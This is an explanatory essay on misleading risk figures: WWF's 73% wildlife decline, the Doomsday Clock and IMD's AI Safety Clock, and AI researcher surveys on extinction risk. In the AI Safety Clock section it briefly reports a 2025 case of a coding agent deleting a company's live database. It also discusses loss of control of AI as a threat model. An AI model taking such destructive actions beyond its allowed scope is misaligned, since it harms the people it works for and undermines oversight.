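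WWF's 2024 press release, *Catastrophic 73% decline in the average size of global wildlife populations*, had the best caveat and one of the worst headlines. A footnote explained that the figure is an average proportional change, "not the number of individual animals lost, nor the number of populations lost". Further down, WWF warned that successive editions are not directly comparable. But the web page's title was "Wildlife Populations Down 73% Since 1970", and its description for social media was similar. Both left out "average" and "monitored", and people who saw only a shared link would have missed the footnote. The Zoological Society of London chose a plainer headline, *Monitored wildlife populations have decreased on average by 73%* (2024).

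The press release's headline also describes a decline in the average size of populations, which is different from an average decline in their size. In Brown's example, the average size of the three populations falls from 3,417 animals to 3,015, or 12 per cent, the same as the fall in the total. Taken literally, then, a 73 per cent decline in average size means that 73 per cent of the animals in the monitored populations have gone, which is the misreading WWF tried to prevent in the footnote.

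WWF used the phrase again in 2026. Its press release, published by 3BL Media as *Amid an average 73% decline in wildlife population sizes*, opened with a "stark 73% decline in the average size of monitored wildlife populations". Maura Barrett (2026) repeated the wording for Scripps News in *Wildlife populations have shrunk 73% since 1970*, and 王 used the Chinese equivalent in the Xinhua report.

### The change of tone in 2026

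WWF called the 2024 report *A System in Peril* and the 2026 report *The Science of Hope*. In the 2026 summary, WWF warns that the index "is a global average, so it hides local details" and adds that about half of the populations are stable or increasing. The press release's headline paired the 73 per cent figure with recoveries of tigers, elephants, turtles and tuna.

The data had hardly changed. Our World in Data reported the same shares of declining, stable and increasing populations in 2024. But by 2026 WWF had moved this information from the technical report, where it was in 2022, to the opening summary.

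The more hopeful figure can mislead too. After the press release states that half the populations are stable or increasing, it quotes WWF's chief scientist, Rebecca Shaw, calling recovery a "documented, repeatable outcome of sustained action". The recoveries of tigers and turtles support her claim. But the populations in that half are not all conservation successes. A population can be stable because it was never in trouble, and it can grow for reasons unrelated to conservation.

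### Did the caveats reach the headlines?

In 2018 NBC News tweeted that vertebrate populations had dropped "an average of 60%", but AFP, The Guardian and Fortune all left out the word "average". The science writer Tom Chivers objected on Twitter on launch day, and Brown's article appeared two days later. Scientific American's headline, *Human Pressures Have Shrunk Wildlife Populations by 60 Percent*, was fairly careful, but the article began by saying that humans had "wiped out" about 60 per cent of wildlife populations.

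Universities had the same difficulty in 2020. The University of Cambridge (2020) announced that global populations had "declined by over two-thirds", while Oxford Martin School's *New report reveals two-thirds decline in wildlife populations on average since 1970* (2020) included the qualification "on average".

Coverage in 2022 was mixed. Axios left the word "average" out of its headline, *Wildlife populations have declined by 69% since 1970, new report says* (2022). Elton (2022), writing for Euronews, began with populations that had "plunged by more than two thirds" and mentioned the average lower down. But in the New York Times, Einhorn's *Researchers Report a Staggering Decline in Wildlife. Here's How to Understand It* explained the number for readers who might have misunderstood it.

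In October 2026 Reuters put the caveat in its headline, *Populations of wild species fell by an average of 73%* (2026), and explained in the article that the figure is not a headcount. Price's headline for Inside Climate News, *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (2026), gave no percentage, and "on average" appeared just below it. The Scripps and Xinhua headlines gave the 73 per cent figure without "average", though Scripps added that there was still a case for hope, and the Xinhua article reported that half the populations were stable or growing.

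These headlines are better than those of 2018, because none describes the 73 per cent as the share of animals lost or species extinct, but they are too few to represent the world's press. On launch day, Our World in Data (2026) predicted that many headlines would get the figure wrong, as they had in previous years.

Discover Wildlife, BBC Wildlife magazine's website, followed WWF's change to a more hopeful tone but described the number less accurately in 2026 than it had in 2018. Its 2018 article, *Humans have caused wild animal populations to drop by 60% since 1970*, included "an average of 60 per cent" in the text. The 2024 headline was a warning that the next five years would "determine the future of life on Earth". The 2026 article, *WWF Living Planet Report 2026 reveals "rational basis for hope"*, is far more cheerful, but it gives the decline in wildlife populations as 73 per cent,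 without "average" or "monitored".

### The index in the biodiversity agreements

The index was one of the indicators for the Aichi targets, which governments agreed in Japan in 2010 under the 1992 UN Convention on Biological Diversity. By 2020 they had fully met none of the targets. At the COP15 summit in Montreal in December 2022, governments agreed a new set, the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which includes a pledge to protect 30 per cent of the planet by 2030. Shortly before the summit, Westveer and colleagues wrote that the index would again be one of the indicators for monitoring progress.

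An indicator for this purpose has to show what happens after the targets are set, and the headline figure does this poorly because it measures change since 1970. If the decline stopped in 2022 and populations then grew by an average of 2.5 per cent a year until 2030, the recovery would be remarkable, but the headline would improve only from a 73 per cent decline to 67 per cent. Newspapers could still report that two-thirds of wildlife had gone. New data and the removal of non-native species moved the figure by almost as much between 2022 and 2024. Officials who want to check progress should therefore compare the yearly values within a single edition.

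WWF has also used the figure to lobby for particular decisions. In 2018 its director general, Marco Lambertini, told AFP that the world needed "a new global deal for nature". In 3BL Media's *WWF Report Reveals Staggering Extent of Human Impact on Planet*, WWF linked that year's report to the international reviews due in 2020. When the 69 per cent figure came out, Carter Roberts, head of WWF in the United States, asked Congress for significantly more money for global conservation in that year's funding bills. The 2024 report came out shortly before the next biodiversity summit, in Colombia, and AFP called the index "an international reference".

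All of these requests came from WWF, a campaigning organisation, so they are evidence of what it wanted from politicians, not of what politicians did. The 69 per cent figure also gives no reason to choose one request over another, whether for conservation funding, protected areas or changes to farming.

Organisations that speak to governments have also misquoted the index. Our World in Data's explainer cites a World Economic Forum headline, "We've lost 60% of wildlife in less than 50 years". The Forum later described the 2022 result correctly, as an average decline of 69 per cent.

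### Did the figure help or harm?

The main argument for the headline figure is that it draws attention to a problem that is hard to picture. News organisations around the world report each edition, and WWF's leaders use the interviews to explain what they want governments to do. People who remember only that wildlife is in serious decline still remember something that other evidence supports. WWF's 2026 report cites three other measures: the extinction risk of species, the share of original biodiversity that remains in each region, and the rate of documented extinctions, which is at least 100 times the rate before humans. All three are getting worse, which supports the direction of the index, but they measure different things and so cannot confirm the 73 per cent.

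In a 2018 article for The Atlantic, excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, Ed Yong defended correcting the headlines against the objection that it is pedantic when the situation is so bad. He argued that people who issue warnings about the planet need to be especially precise when conspiracy theories are spreading, and that if only a number's impact mattered, they might as well make it up.

The misreadings have made it easy for WWF's opponents to criticise it. In *Have we really wiped out half of all animals?*, a column for the website Spiked, Lyons (2018) advised readers to take the report with "a big pinch of salt". The index doesn't measure the loss his title refers to. He also quoted a mistaken WWF explanation that described populations as "well over half the size they were in 1970" after a 60 per cent decline, which leaves 40 per cent.

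After the 2022 edition, Heins called the figure a "scare story" in *Scientists Debunk Alarmist Claim That Vertebrates Declined 69% Since 1970* and linked its publication to the Montreal summit. He relied on the finding by Leung and colleagues that removing 2.4 per cent of populations reverses the trend, but wrongly treated it as a refutation. Such articles show that opponents use the figure to attack WWF, but articles by two hostile writers can't show whether it has made the wider public trust conservationists less.

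Ritchie's main concern is that an average hides the populations that most need help. In the rhino example, a conservationist who saw only the average could overlook both the collapse in Tanzania and the success in Botswana. Distributing money according to the global figure would do real damage. The underlying database is much more useful, because researchers can divide it by region, habitat and type of animal.

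The regional figures have problems too, however. Westveer and colleagues warned against comparing regions, because the species differ and because people had already depleted wildlife in some regions long before 1970. Yet WWF's 2022 press release stated that Latin America and the Caribbean had "fared worst". The regional estimates are also very uncertain. For North America the 2022 estimate was a 20 per cent decline, but the 95 per cent range ran from a 43 per cent decline to a 13 per cent increase. Europe and Central Asia had a similar range. Nature World News listed the regional declines without any ranges, so its readers could not tell that wildlife in two of the five regions might not have declined at all.

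Fatalism is harder to assess. In 2022 Mark Wright, WWF-UK's director of science, said that the war to save nature was "definitely being lost", and a reader could reasonably have concluded that there was little point in trying. WWF's emphasis on hope in 2026 suggests that it takes this risk seriously, but isn't evidence that earlier readers gave up.

There is very little evidence of the figure's effect on policy. Kelley and Simmons could study the American trafficking ratings because some countries had ratings and others did not, and because the ratings changed at different times. The Living Planet Index has one headline figure for the whole world, so there is no comparison group. WWF also tends to publish it shortly before UN summits, when politicians and journalists are already paying more attention to nature. Governments adopted the Kunming-Montreal framework two months after the 69 per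 cent figure appeared, but preparations had begun long before. In its 2022 and 2024 press releases, WWF named the summits it hoped to influence but did not name any law, budget or treaty that had changed because of the index.

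## Minutes to midnight: the Doomsday Clock and the AI Safety Clock

The Living Planet Index may mislead its readers, but ecologists can rerun the calculation and argue about the data, whereas the Doomsday Clock has no calculation behind it. The clock shows the view of a magazine, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, on how close humanity is to destroying itself with technology. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the magazine in 1945. In January 2026 it set the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever before. The Swiss business school IMD has borrowed the idea for AI alone, and in March 2026 it moved its AI Safety Clock to 18 minutes to midnight.

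### How the Bulletin sets the Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock began as a magazine cover in 1947. The artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the hands at seven minutes to midnight because "it suited my eye", according to the Bulletin's history, *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*. The Bulletin has since moved the hands both closer to and further from midnight. They were furthest away in 1991, at 17 minutes, after the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals.

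The magazine's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, decided when to move the hands until his death in 1973. He relied on conversations with scientists and policy experts around the world, according to the University of Chicago's *The Doomsday Clock, explained*. Since then a board of experts, now called the Science and Security Board, has made the decision. Its 18 members meet twice a year and consult the Bulletin's sponsors, who include eight Nobel laureates. The clock originally covered only nuclear weapons, but the Bulletin added climate change in 2007 and now also considers "disruptive technologies" such as AI.

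The board looks at a lot of data but has no formula for turning them into seconds. The Bulletin's list of frequently asked questions, reposted by Middle East Transparent, mentions the number of nuclear weapons, carbon dioxide levels and the rate of sea level rise, and compares the Bulletin to a doctor making a diagnosis. In The Walrus's *The Doomsday Clock*, Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's chief executive, describes the time as a judgement about whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. When asked how the board reaches that judgement, the Bulletin's editor, John Mecklin, replied, "We don't reveal the exact specifics," according to *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*, a critical 2016 article in Scientific American.

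A second on the clock therefore stands for no fixed amount of time or danger. A nuclear war could devastate the world within hours, while Greenland's ice sheet would take a century or more to melt, so the Scientific American article concluded that one minute could represent anything from a day to a hundred years. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, who chaired the Board of Sponsors, agreed that the number was "frankly arbitrary" when he spoke to The New Republic for *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* in January 2018. He said people should look at which way the clock moves and ignore the exact setting.

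Even the direction in which the clock moves can be a poor guide to danger. The hands stayed still during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 because, as Popular Science's *What the heck is the Doomsday Clock* points out, the clock does not follow day-to-day threats. They next moved a year later, away from midnight, after a treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

The board has also treated similar events differently. In 2010 it moved the clock back a minute, citing a climate agreement and progress on nuclear weapons. In 2015 it moved the clock forward despite a major climate deal between the United States and China, and Discover's *The Doomsday Clock in Fiction and Reality* asks whether the Bulletin chose its evidence selectively. The board may have had good reasons, since it was also worried about nuclear weapons in 2015. But it doesn't publish how much weight it gives each factor, so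 outsiders can't tell whether it weighed them consistently.

### What part AI played in the 85 seconds

In *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), which accompanied the latest setting, the Bulletin mainly blames a failure of leadership. It accuses Russia, China, the United States and other major countries of becoming more aggressive and nationalistic. It then discusses three conflicts involving nuclear powers, the approaching end of the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, record temperatures, and "mirror life" (synthetic organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might evade the body's defences). AI comes after all of these, except for an earlier warning that it could help someone design new pathogens.

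The Bulletin gives more detail in *Disruptive technologies* (2026). It worries that armed forces will rely too heavily on AI when they decide whether to use weapons, especially nuclear ones, and that AI will spread disinformation and make it harder for societies to deal with other threats. It also criticises the American government for revoking an executive order on AI safety. Both texts treat AI as a danger mostly because it makes war, disease and political dysfunction worse, and neither discusses AI systems that escape human control.

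The board did not say how many of the four seconds between the 2025 and 2026 settings were due to AI, but some journalists presented AI as a main cause. Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) named only "unregulated AI and 'mirror life'" in the rest of its headline, although the Bulletin had put nuclear weapons first.

In September 2026 the board's chair, Daniel Holz, called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the power of the atom. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported this under the headline *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026), roughly "Only 85 seconds from 'extinction'! Doomsday Clock expert warns: AI is the atomic bomb of our era". The article explained that the clock also covers nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but readers could easily take the 85 seconds as a figure for AI.

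### IMD's AI Safety Clock

IMD launched its *AI Safety Clock* in September 2024. Midnight represents "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", according to IMD's page for the clock. The school assesses AI on three dimensions: sophistication (how well it reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it can act without human input) and execution (its ability to affect the physical world, including through infrastructure and weapons). IMD also considers regulation and companies' safety policies, which could in principle move the clock back.

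So far it has only moved forward.

| Date | Minutes to midnight | How IMD described autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Early signs of agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | First breakthroughs in agentic AI |
| February 2025 | 24 | Proliferation of autonomous agents |
| September 2025 | 20 | Deployment of agents at enterprise scale |
| March 2026 | 18 | Agentic AI goes mainstream |

IMD's page still showed 18 minutes in early December 2026, and the school appears to have published no later reading.

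IMD defines midnight loosely. In its launch notice, IMD (2024) described it as the point when uncontrolled artificial general intelligence "could inflict significant harm on humanity". A year later, IMD (2025) defined it as the moment when such a system "could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned with human interests". The later wording is odd because an uncontrolled system is already out of control.

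The school also defines uncontrolled artificial general intelligence in two ways. One covers any autonomous AI system that operates without human oversight and could cause significant harm. The coding agent that deleted a company's live database in 2025 nearly meets that definition, so midnight may already have passed. The other requires excellent cognitive abilities, high autonomy in many environments and the ability to act physically, and by that standard midnight could be far away.

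### Could an outsider reproduce a move?

To reproduce the move from 20 to 18 minutes, an outsider would need to know which developments IMD counted, how it scored them, how it weighted the three dimensions and how it converted the result into minutes. IMD says it tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds on a "proprietary dashboard", but it publishes no scores, weights or conversion rule. Its table of the first year's readings has only short verbal entries for each dimension.

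IMD's (2026) long article justifying the move doesn't fill the gap. It covers new AI models, chip deals, humanoid robots, drones in Ukraine and 4,000 job cuts at the payments company Block. Some of these bear on whether people could lose control of AI, but the job cuts have no obvious connection to it. IMD also reports that the European Union had begun enforcing its AI law and that an American standards agency had started work on rules for AI agents. These should presumably count in the other direction, but the article doesn't give their effect in minutes.

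IMD may have counted one development twice. In September 2025 it wrote that agentic AI had "crossed from experimentation to mainstream deployment", and moved the clock by four minutes. In March 2026 it used the same words to describe what it called the most defining shift of the previous six months, and moved the clock by two more. The second shift may have been much larger than the first, but IMD did not publish the scores that would show this.

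An outsider could not reproduce a move of the Doomsday Clock either, but the Bulletin does not claim that one could. IMD, however, contrasts its "more rigorous approach" with the subjective probabilities that well-known AI researchers and executives have given. Its method does combine more sources than one person's guess, but without the scores, readers have to trust IMD's judgement just as they would a researcher's.

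### Why 85 seconds and 18 minutes can't be compared

Eighteen minutes is 1,080 seconds, or nearly 13 times 85 seconds. But the clocks are alike only in appearance, so this gap does not show that AI is a distant worry compared with nuclear war and climate change, or that IMD is much less alarmed than the Bulletin.

| | Doomsday Clock | AI Safety Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | Destruction of civilisation by human technology | Uncontrolled artificial general intelligence that could do significant harm |
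| Dangers covered | Nuclear, climate, biological and technological, including AI | Uncontrolled AI |
| First setting | 7 minutes (1947) | 29 minutes (2024) |
| Furthest from midnight | 17 minutes (1991) | 29 minutes (2024) |
| Latest setting | 85 seconds (January 2026) | 18 minutes (March 2026) |

IMD's closest reading to midnight is still further away than the Doomsday Clock has ever been, including at the end of the Cold War. IMD moved its clock forward two minutes in March 2026, and the same move would have taken the Doomsday Clock past midnight. The two clocks could not share a scale even if both publishers defined a minute, because "significant harm" is a much lower threshold than the end of civilisation.

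### A scale with little room left

Langsdorf seems not to have expected anyone to want to move the hand back beyond a quarter to twelve. The Bulletin did so only in 1991, according to National Geographic's *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*. It is now running short of room near midnight instead, and its moves have become much smaller.

| Year | New setting | Move towards midnight |
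|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 2017 | 2 minutes 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 2018 | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | 1 second |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | 4 seconds |

The Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026) reports that the Bulletin switched from minutes to seconds to address rapid global changes. In 2018, Krauss had given The New Republic a more practical reason for smaller steps. He expected them if the world became more dangerous, because "people want there to be real estate left between now and doomsday".

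If he was right, the size of a move depends partly on how close the hand already is to midnight, so readers can't compare moves even on the same clock. The war in Ukraine was the main reason for a ten-second move in 2023, but that doesn't make it a twelfth as serious as the events behind the two-minute move in 2015. Krauss also told readers not to treat a difference of ten seconds as significant. Seven years later, in 2025, the Bulletin moved the hand by one second and wrote that even this "should be taken as an indication of extreme danger".

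IMD's clock started farther from midnight but moved 11 minutes closer in its first 18 months. At that rate, it would reach midnight in about August 2028. IMD says it isn't predicting a date, but a clock makes this calculation seem natural because the hands of a real clock move at a steady speed and always reach twelve.

The AI Safety Clock also slowed, moving nine minutes in its first year and two in the next six months. IMD described the release of new models during those six months as "relentless". Either IMD thought the danger was growing more slowly, or it had begun making smaller moves to leave room before midnight. The published readings don't show which.

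### Does anyone mistake a clock for data?

Defenders of the Doomsday Clock reply that these criticisms miss the point because the clock is openly a symbol. Krauss said that he uses inexact analogies whenever he explains physics to the public, and that governments will do nothing about dangers the public isn't aware of. In remarks reported in Nextgov's *Shrugging Toward Doomsday* (2018), Bronson argued that people find it easier to have opinions about the Kardashians than about nuclear risk, and that the clock lets them talk about whether the world is safer than it was a year ago. The Bulletin also publishes its reasons for the clock's setting and proposes remedies, which in 2026 included talks between the United States, Russia and China on AI in nuclear command systems.

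Many journalists treat the Doomsday Clock's setting as an expert finding about the level of danger, though few people can believe that the world will end in 85 seconds. The Daily Beast's *Doomsday Clock Inches Closer to Midnight Than Ever Before* (2026) called the setting a "harrowing calculation", though it told readers that the clock was symbolic. The Dispatch's *Threat Level Midnight Forever*, a hostile article about the 2023 setting, quotes CNN's headline that the clock "reveals how close we are to total annihilation" and a similar one from ABC News. It objects that news organisations present an advocacy group's opinion as objectively authoritative. Even Mecklin told Scientific American he understood the tendency to turn the clock into "some kind of metric".

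The defence therefore works only if the clock's message is that a group of knowledgeable people is more worried than it was last year. The Bulletin could say that in a sentence, but far fewer people would hear it. The clock draws more attention because its number looks precise, but that apparent precision also misleads people.

The defence is weaker for IMD, because the school wants its clock to be both a symbol and an assessment. It has called the clock a "metaphorical risk gauge", but it also stresses quantitative metrics and real-time tracking. A launch announcement, published by Electronics Media as *AI Safety Clock shows current level of risk to humanity*, describes the clock as a way to "measure the threat". A reader who treated the clock's 18 minutes as a measurement would be following IMD's own description.

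### Have the announcements changed anything?

The announcements attract attention, at least briefly. In 2016 the clock was among the top trending topics on Twitter, although the Scientific American article doubted that anyone would still be discussing it the next day. Critics quoted by National Geographic worry that "if everything's a crisis, then nothing's a crisis", and that constant alarm makes people pay less attention.

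Researchers do not appear to have tested either claim. The closest study, which the Bulletin itself published, is *Apocalypse now?* by Samuel Justin Sinclair and David Silbersweig. They compared clock settings with data on deaths and mental health, according to their employer, the hospital group Mass General Brigham. Psychiatric Times' *It Is 85 Seconds to a Midnight Global Catastrophe* (2026) reports that the settings correlated with higher mortality from suicide, substance disorders and unintentional injuries.

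This is weak evidence that the clock, or the danger it represents, affects health. With one exception, in 2010, every move since 1991 has been towards midnight, so the settings will correlate with almost anything that increased over the same decades. The comparison also treats the settings as data, although Krauss called them arbitrary. Sinclair describes the study as "a first step", with limitations, and it did not examine how people react to an announcement.

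A better test would be fairly easy to run. The Bulletin announces the setting in late January each year, so researchers could compare polls and internet searches from just before and after the announcement. They could also show the clock to some randomly chosen people, give others the same warning in words, and ask both groups a month later what they remembered and whether they had acted on it.

The clock's effects on policy would be harder to detect, because policy also affects the clock. Bronson told The Walrus that arms control agreements tend to push the hands back. Treaties would therefore coincide with settings further from midnight even if the clock had no influence on negotiators.

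## What AI researchers say in surveys about extinction: the 5 and 10 per cent figures

A survey is easier to check than a clock because its organisers can publish whom they invited, what they asked and how people answered. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Two popular claims come from its surveys: that AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 per cent, and that half of them put it at 10 per cent or more. Almost the same set of answers can produce both claims, even though they seem to conflict.

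### The 162 answers behind "half of AI researchers"

For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Katja Grace and her colleagues contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. They received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17 per cent. They put many questions to only a random subset of respondents to keep the questionnaire short.

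One subset estimated the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or "similarly permanent and severe ...". The median among the 149 people who answered was 5 per cent. Another subset answered the same question with a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median among the 162 people who answered that version was 10 per cent.

A median of 10 per cent means that at least half the answers were 10 per cent or higher. Sundin counts 81 such answers out of 162 in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the website Warp News. The phrase "half of AI researchers" refers to those 81 people.

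All respondents were also asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would one day exist. They then divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The worst outcome got a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 14 per cent. Nearly half (48 per cent) gave it at least 10 per cent, and a quarter gave it zero.

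The 10 per cent median is odd because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts suggests that the discrepancy could be noise, since different people answered the two questions, or that a more specific story may have seemed more believable.

### One question, three possible headlines

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023. It invited authors from six publication venues instead of two and offered each $50. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 per cent) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, and the peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the share of high answers for each wording of the question.

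| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" result of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The narrower question again got the higher answers. With samples this large, noise is an unlikely explanation.

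The first row alone could support a headline of 5 per cent, of 16 per cent, or of "nearly half say 10 per cent or more". The mean is about three times the median because some people gave very high answers, which raise the mean but not the median. The median describes a researcher in the middle of the group. The mean makes more sense if you treat every respondent as equally likely to be right, though it gives a lot of influence to a few people who answer 90 per cent.

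A median can also exaggerate a small difference. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5 and 10 per cent. The share of people who answered at least 10 per cent was 47 per cent in the first row and 51 per cent in the second, and this difference of about four percentage points doubled the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

The answers also depended on the format of the question. When respondents had to divide 100 per cent among good and bad outcomes, they gave the worst outcome 9 per cent on average. The same people gave much higher average answers to the questions about extinction alone.

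The trend also depends on which summary statistic is used. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share who gave it at least 10 per cent fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The median stayed at 5 per cent, the same as in 2016. Meanwhile, the year by which researchers collectively gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

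AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but appears not to have published the results. In July 2025, Grace said they should be out soon, replying to a forum post titled *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). AI Impacts also promised them "soon" in the *FAQ* on its methods. Anyone who quotes the 5 per cent in late 2026 is therefore quoting opinions from October 2023.

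### What campaigners and journalists left out

Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, made the 10 per cent figure a main argument of a popular talk in 2023. According to Sundin, Harris's website stated that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 per cent or greater chance "that humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". This wording keeps the inability to control AI as the cause but leaves out disempowerment, and it presents the answers of 81 people as the view of half of all AI researchers.

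Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, went further in TIME, writing that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing human extinction. He did not mention loss of control, and the median answer to the broader question, which did not specify it either, was 5 per cent. In the New York Times, Yuval Noah Harari and his co-authors cited "over 700 top academics", although only 162 people had answered the relevant question.

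BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go Extinct* quoted Harris's 10 per cent in the article but not in the headline. Taken literally, the headline is an understatement, because three quarters of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability above zero and so believed that something of the kind could happen.

Journalists treated the 2023 survey in much the same way. Gizmodo's headline gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction and left out disempowerment. IFLScience called the 5 per cent figure a mean, but the mean was 16.2 per cent. Semafor reported that a majority "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat, but the correct wording was "at least 5%". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead gives "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", although the median answer to that question was 5 per cent.

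The claim also reached legislative debates. *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, about a debate in the UK House of Lords, says that "a majority" of researchers in 2022 gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In fact, 48 per cent did so on the question put to everyone and exactly half did on the question about control, neither of which is a majority.

Some of the confusion began in the survey paper. Grace and colleagues wrote that between 41 and 51 per cent of respondents saw a "greater than 10%" chance, but their chart counts people who answered 10 per cent or higher. IFLScience copied their sentence. Because many respondents answered exactly 10 per cent, the two counts could differ a lot.

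AI Impacts accepts that the shorthand "risk of extinction" can mislead. Some respondents mentioned other catastrophes in their written comments, and the survey can't show how much of the probability they gave was for literal extinction.

Most of the headlines also left out the researchers' optimism. In 2023, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of them still gave the worst outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Sundin found that twice as many respondents in 2022 gave at least a 50 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome as to an extremely bad one, and he suggested the headline "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!"

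### Did worried researchers answer more often?

Sundin's main objection is that 162 answers from 4,271 invitations is a response rate of 4 per cent. This is unfair, because AI Impacts chose at random who would see the question. According to its FAQ, an average of 96 per cent of the people who saw an ordinary question in 2023 answered it. Using a random subset of 162 makes the result less precise, with a margin of about eight percentage points either way, but not more biased. Sundin's complaint that campaigners chose the question with the higher median is stronger.

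The more serious problem is that about five in six of those invited didn't reply. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the survey. AI Impacts replies that its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey.

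Its best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 per cent, so the figure can't come only from people who responded because they were alarmed. But the same result weakens the 5 per cent as expert opinion, because some of these respondents could not remember thinking about the subject before. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts had limited exposure to basic ideas in AI safety.

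Several researchers told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions were slanted. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read them and declined to take part. He objected that some required him to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The question about five outcomes does require this, but the three questions specifically about extinction do not. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful risk analysis, and this objection is harder to answer.

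Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential threats from AI. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to extinction from AI. AI Impacts says in its FAQ that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce bias.

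Breezy Scroll quotes Grace as saying that researchers' general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" is much more telling than the exact figure. The survey is far better evidence of that general belief than it is for choosing between 5 and 10 per cent.

### Lower estimates from superforecasters

Skilled forecasters give much lower figures. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate short-range predictions, and experts on existential risks. They exchanged arguments and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

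The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent. The median was 3 per cent among AI experts and 4.75 per cent among experts on existential risk in general. These questions covered only extinction, so the figures are not directly comparable with AI Impacts' 5 per cent, which also includes disempowerment.

The experts were not a representative sample either. About 42 per cent of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters, and suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for nuclear and biological risks, so general pessimism may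 explain part of the gap.

The institute also tested the effect of question format in a separate survey of college graduates. Some of them saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, because a researcher who meant one in a million would probably type 0 or 1, not 5. Apparently nobody has tested the effect on AI researchers, though it would be easy to do.

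### Two camps 250 times apart

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, began with a median estimate of 0.10 per cent for the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The 11 worried experts began with a median of 25 per cent, 250 times as high. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the sceptics' median was 0.12 per cent and the worried experts' was 20 per cent.

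The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the factor of 250 doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. Discussion did little to reduce their disagreement, even though the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the typical worried expert spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

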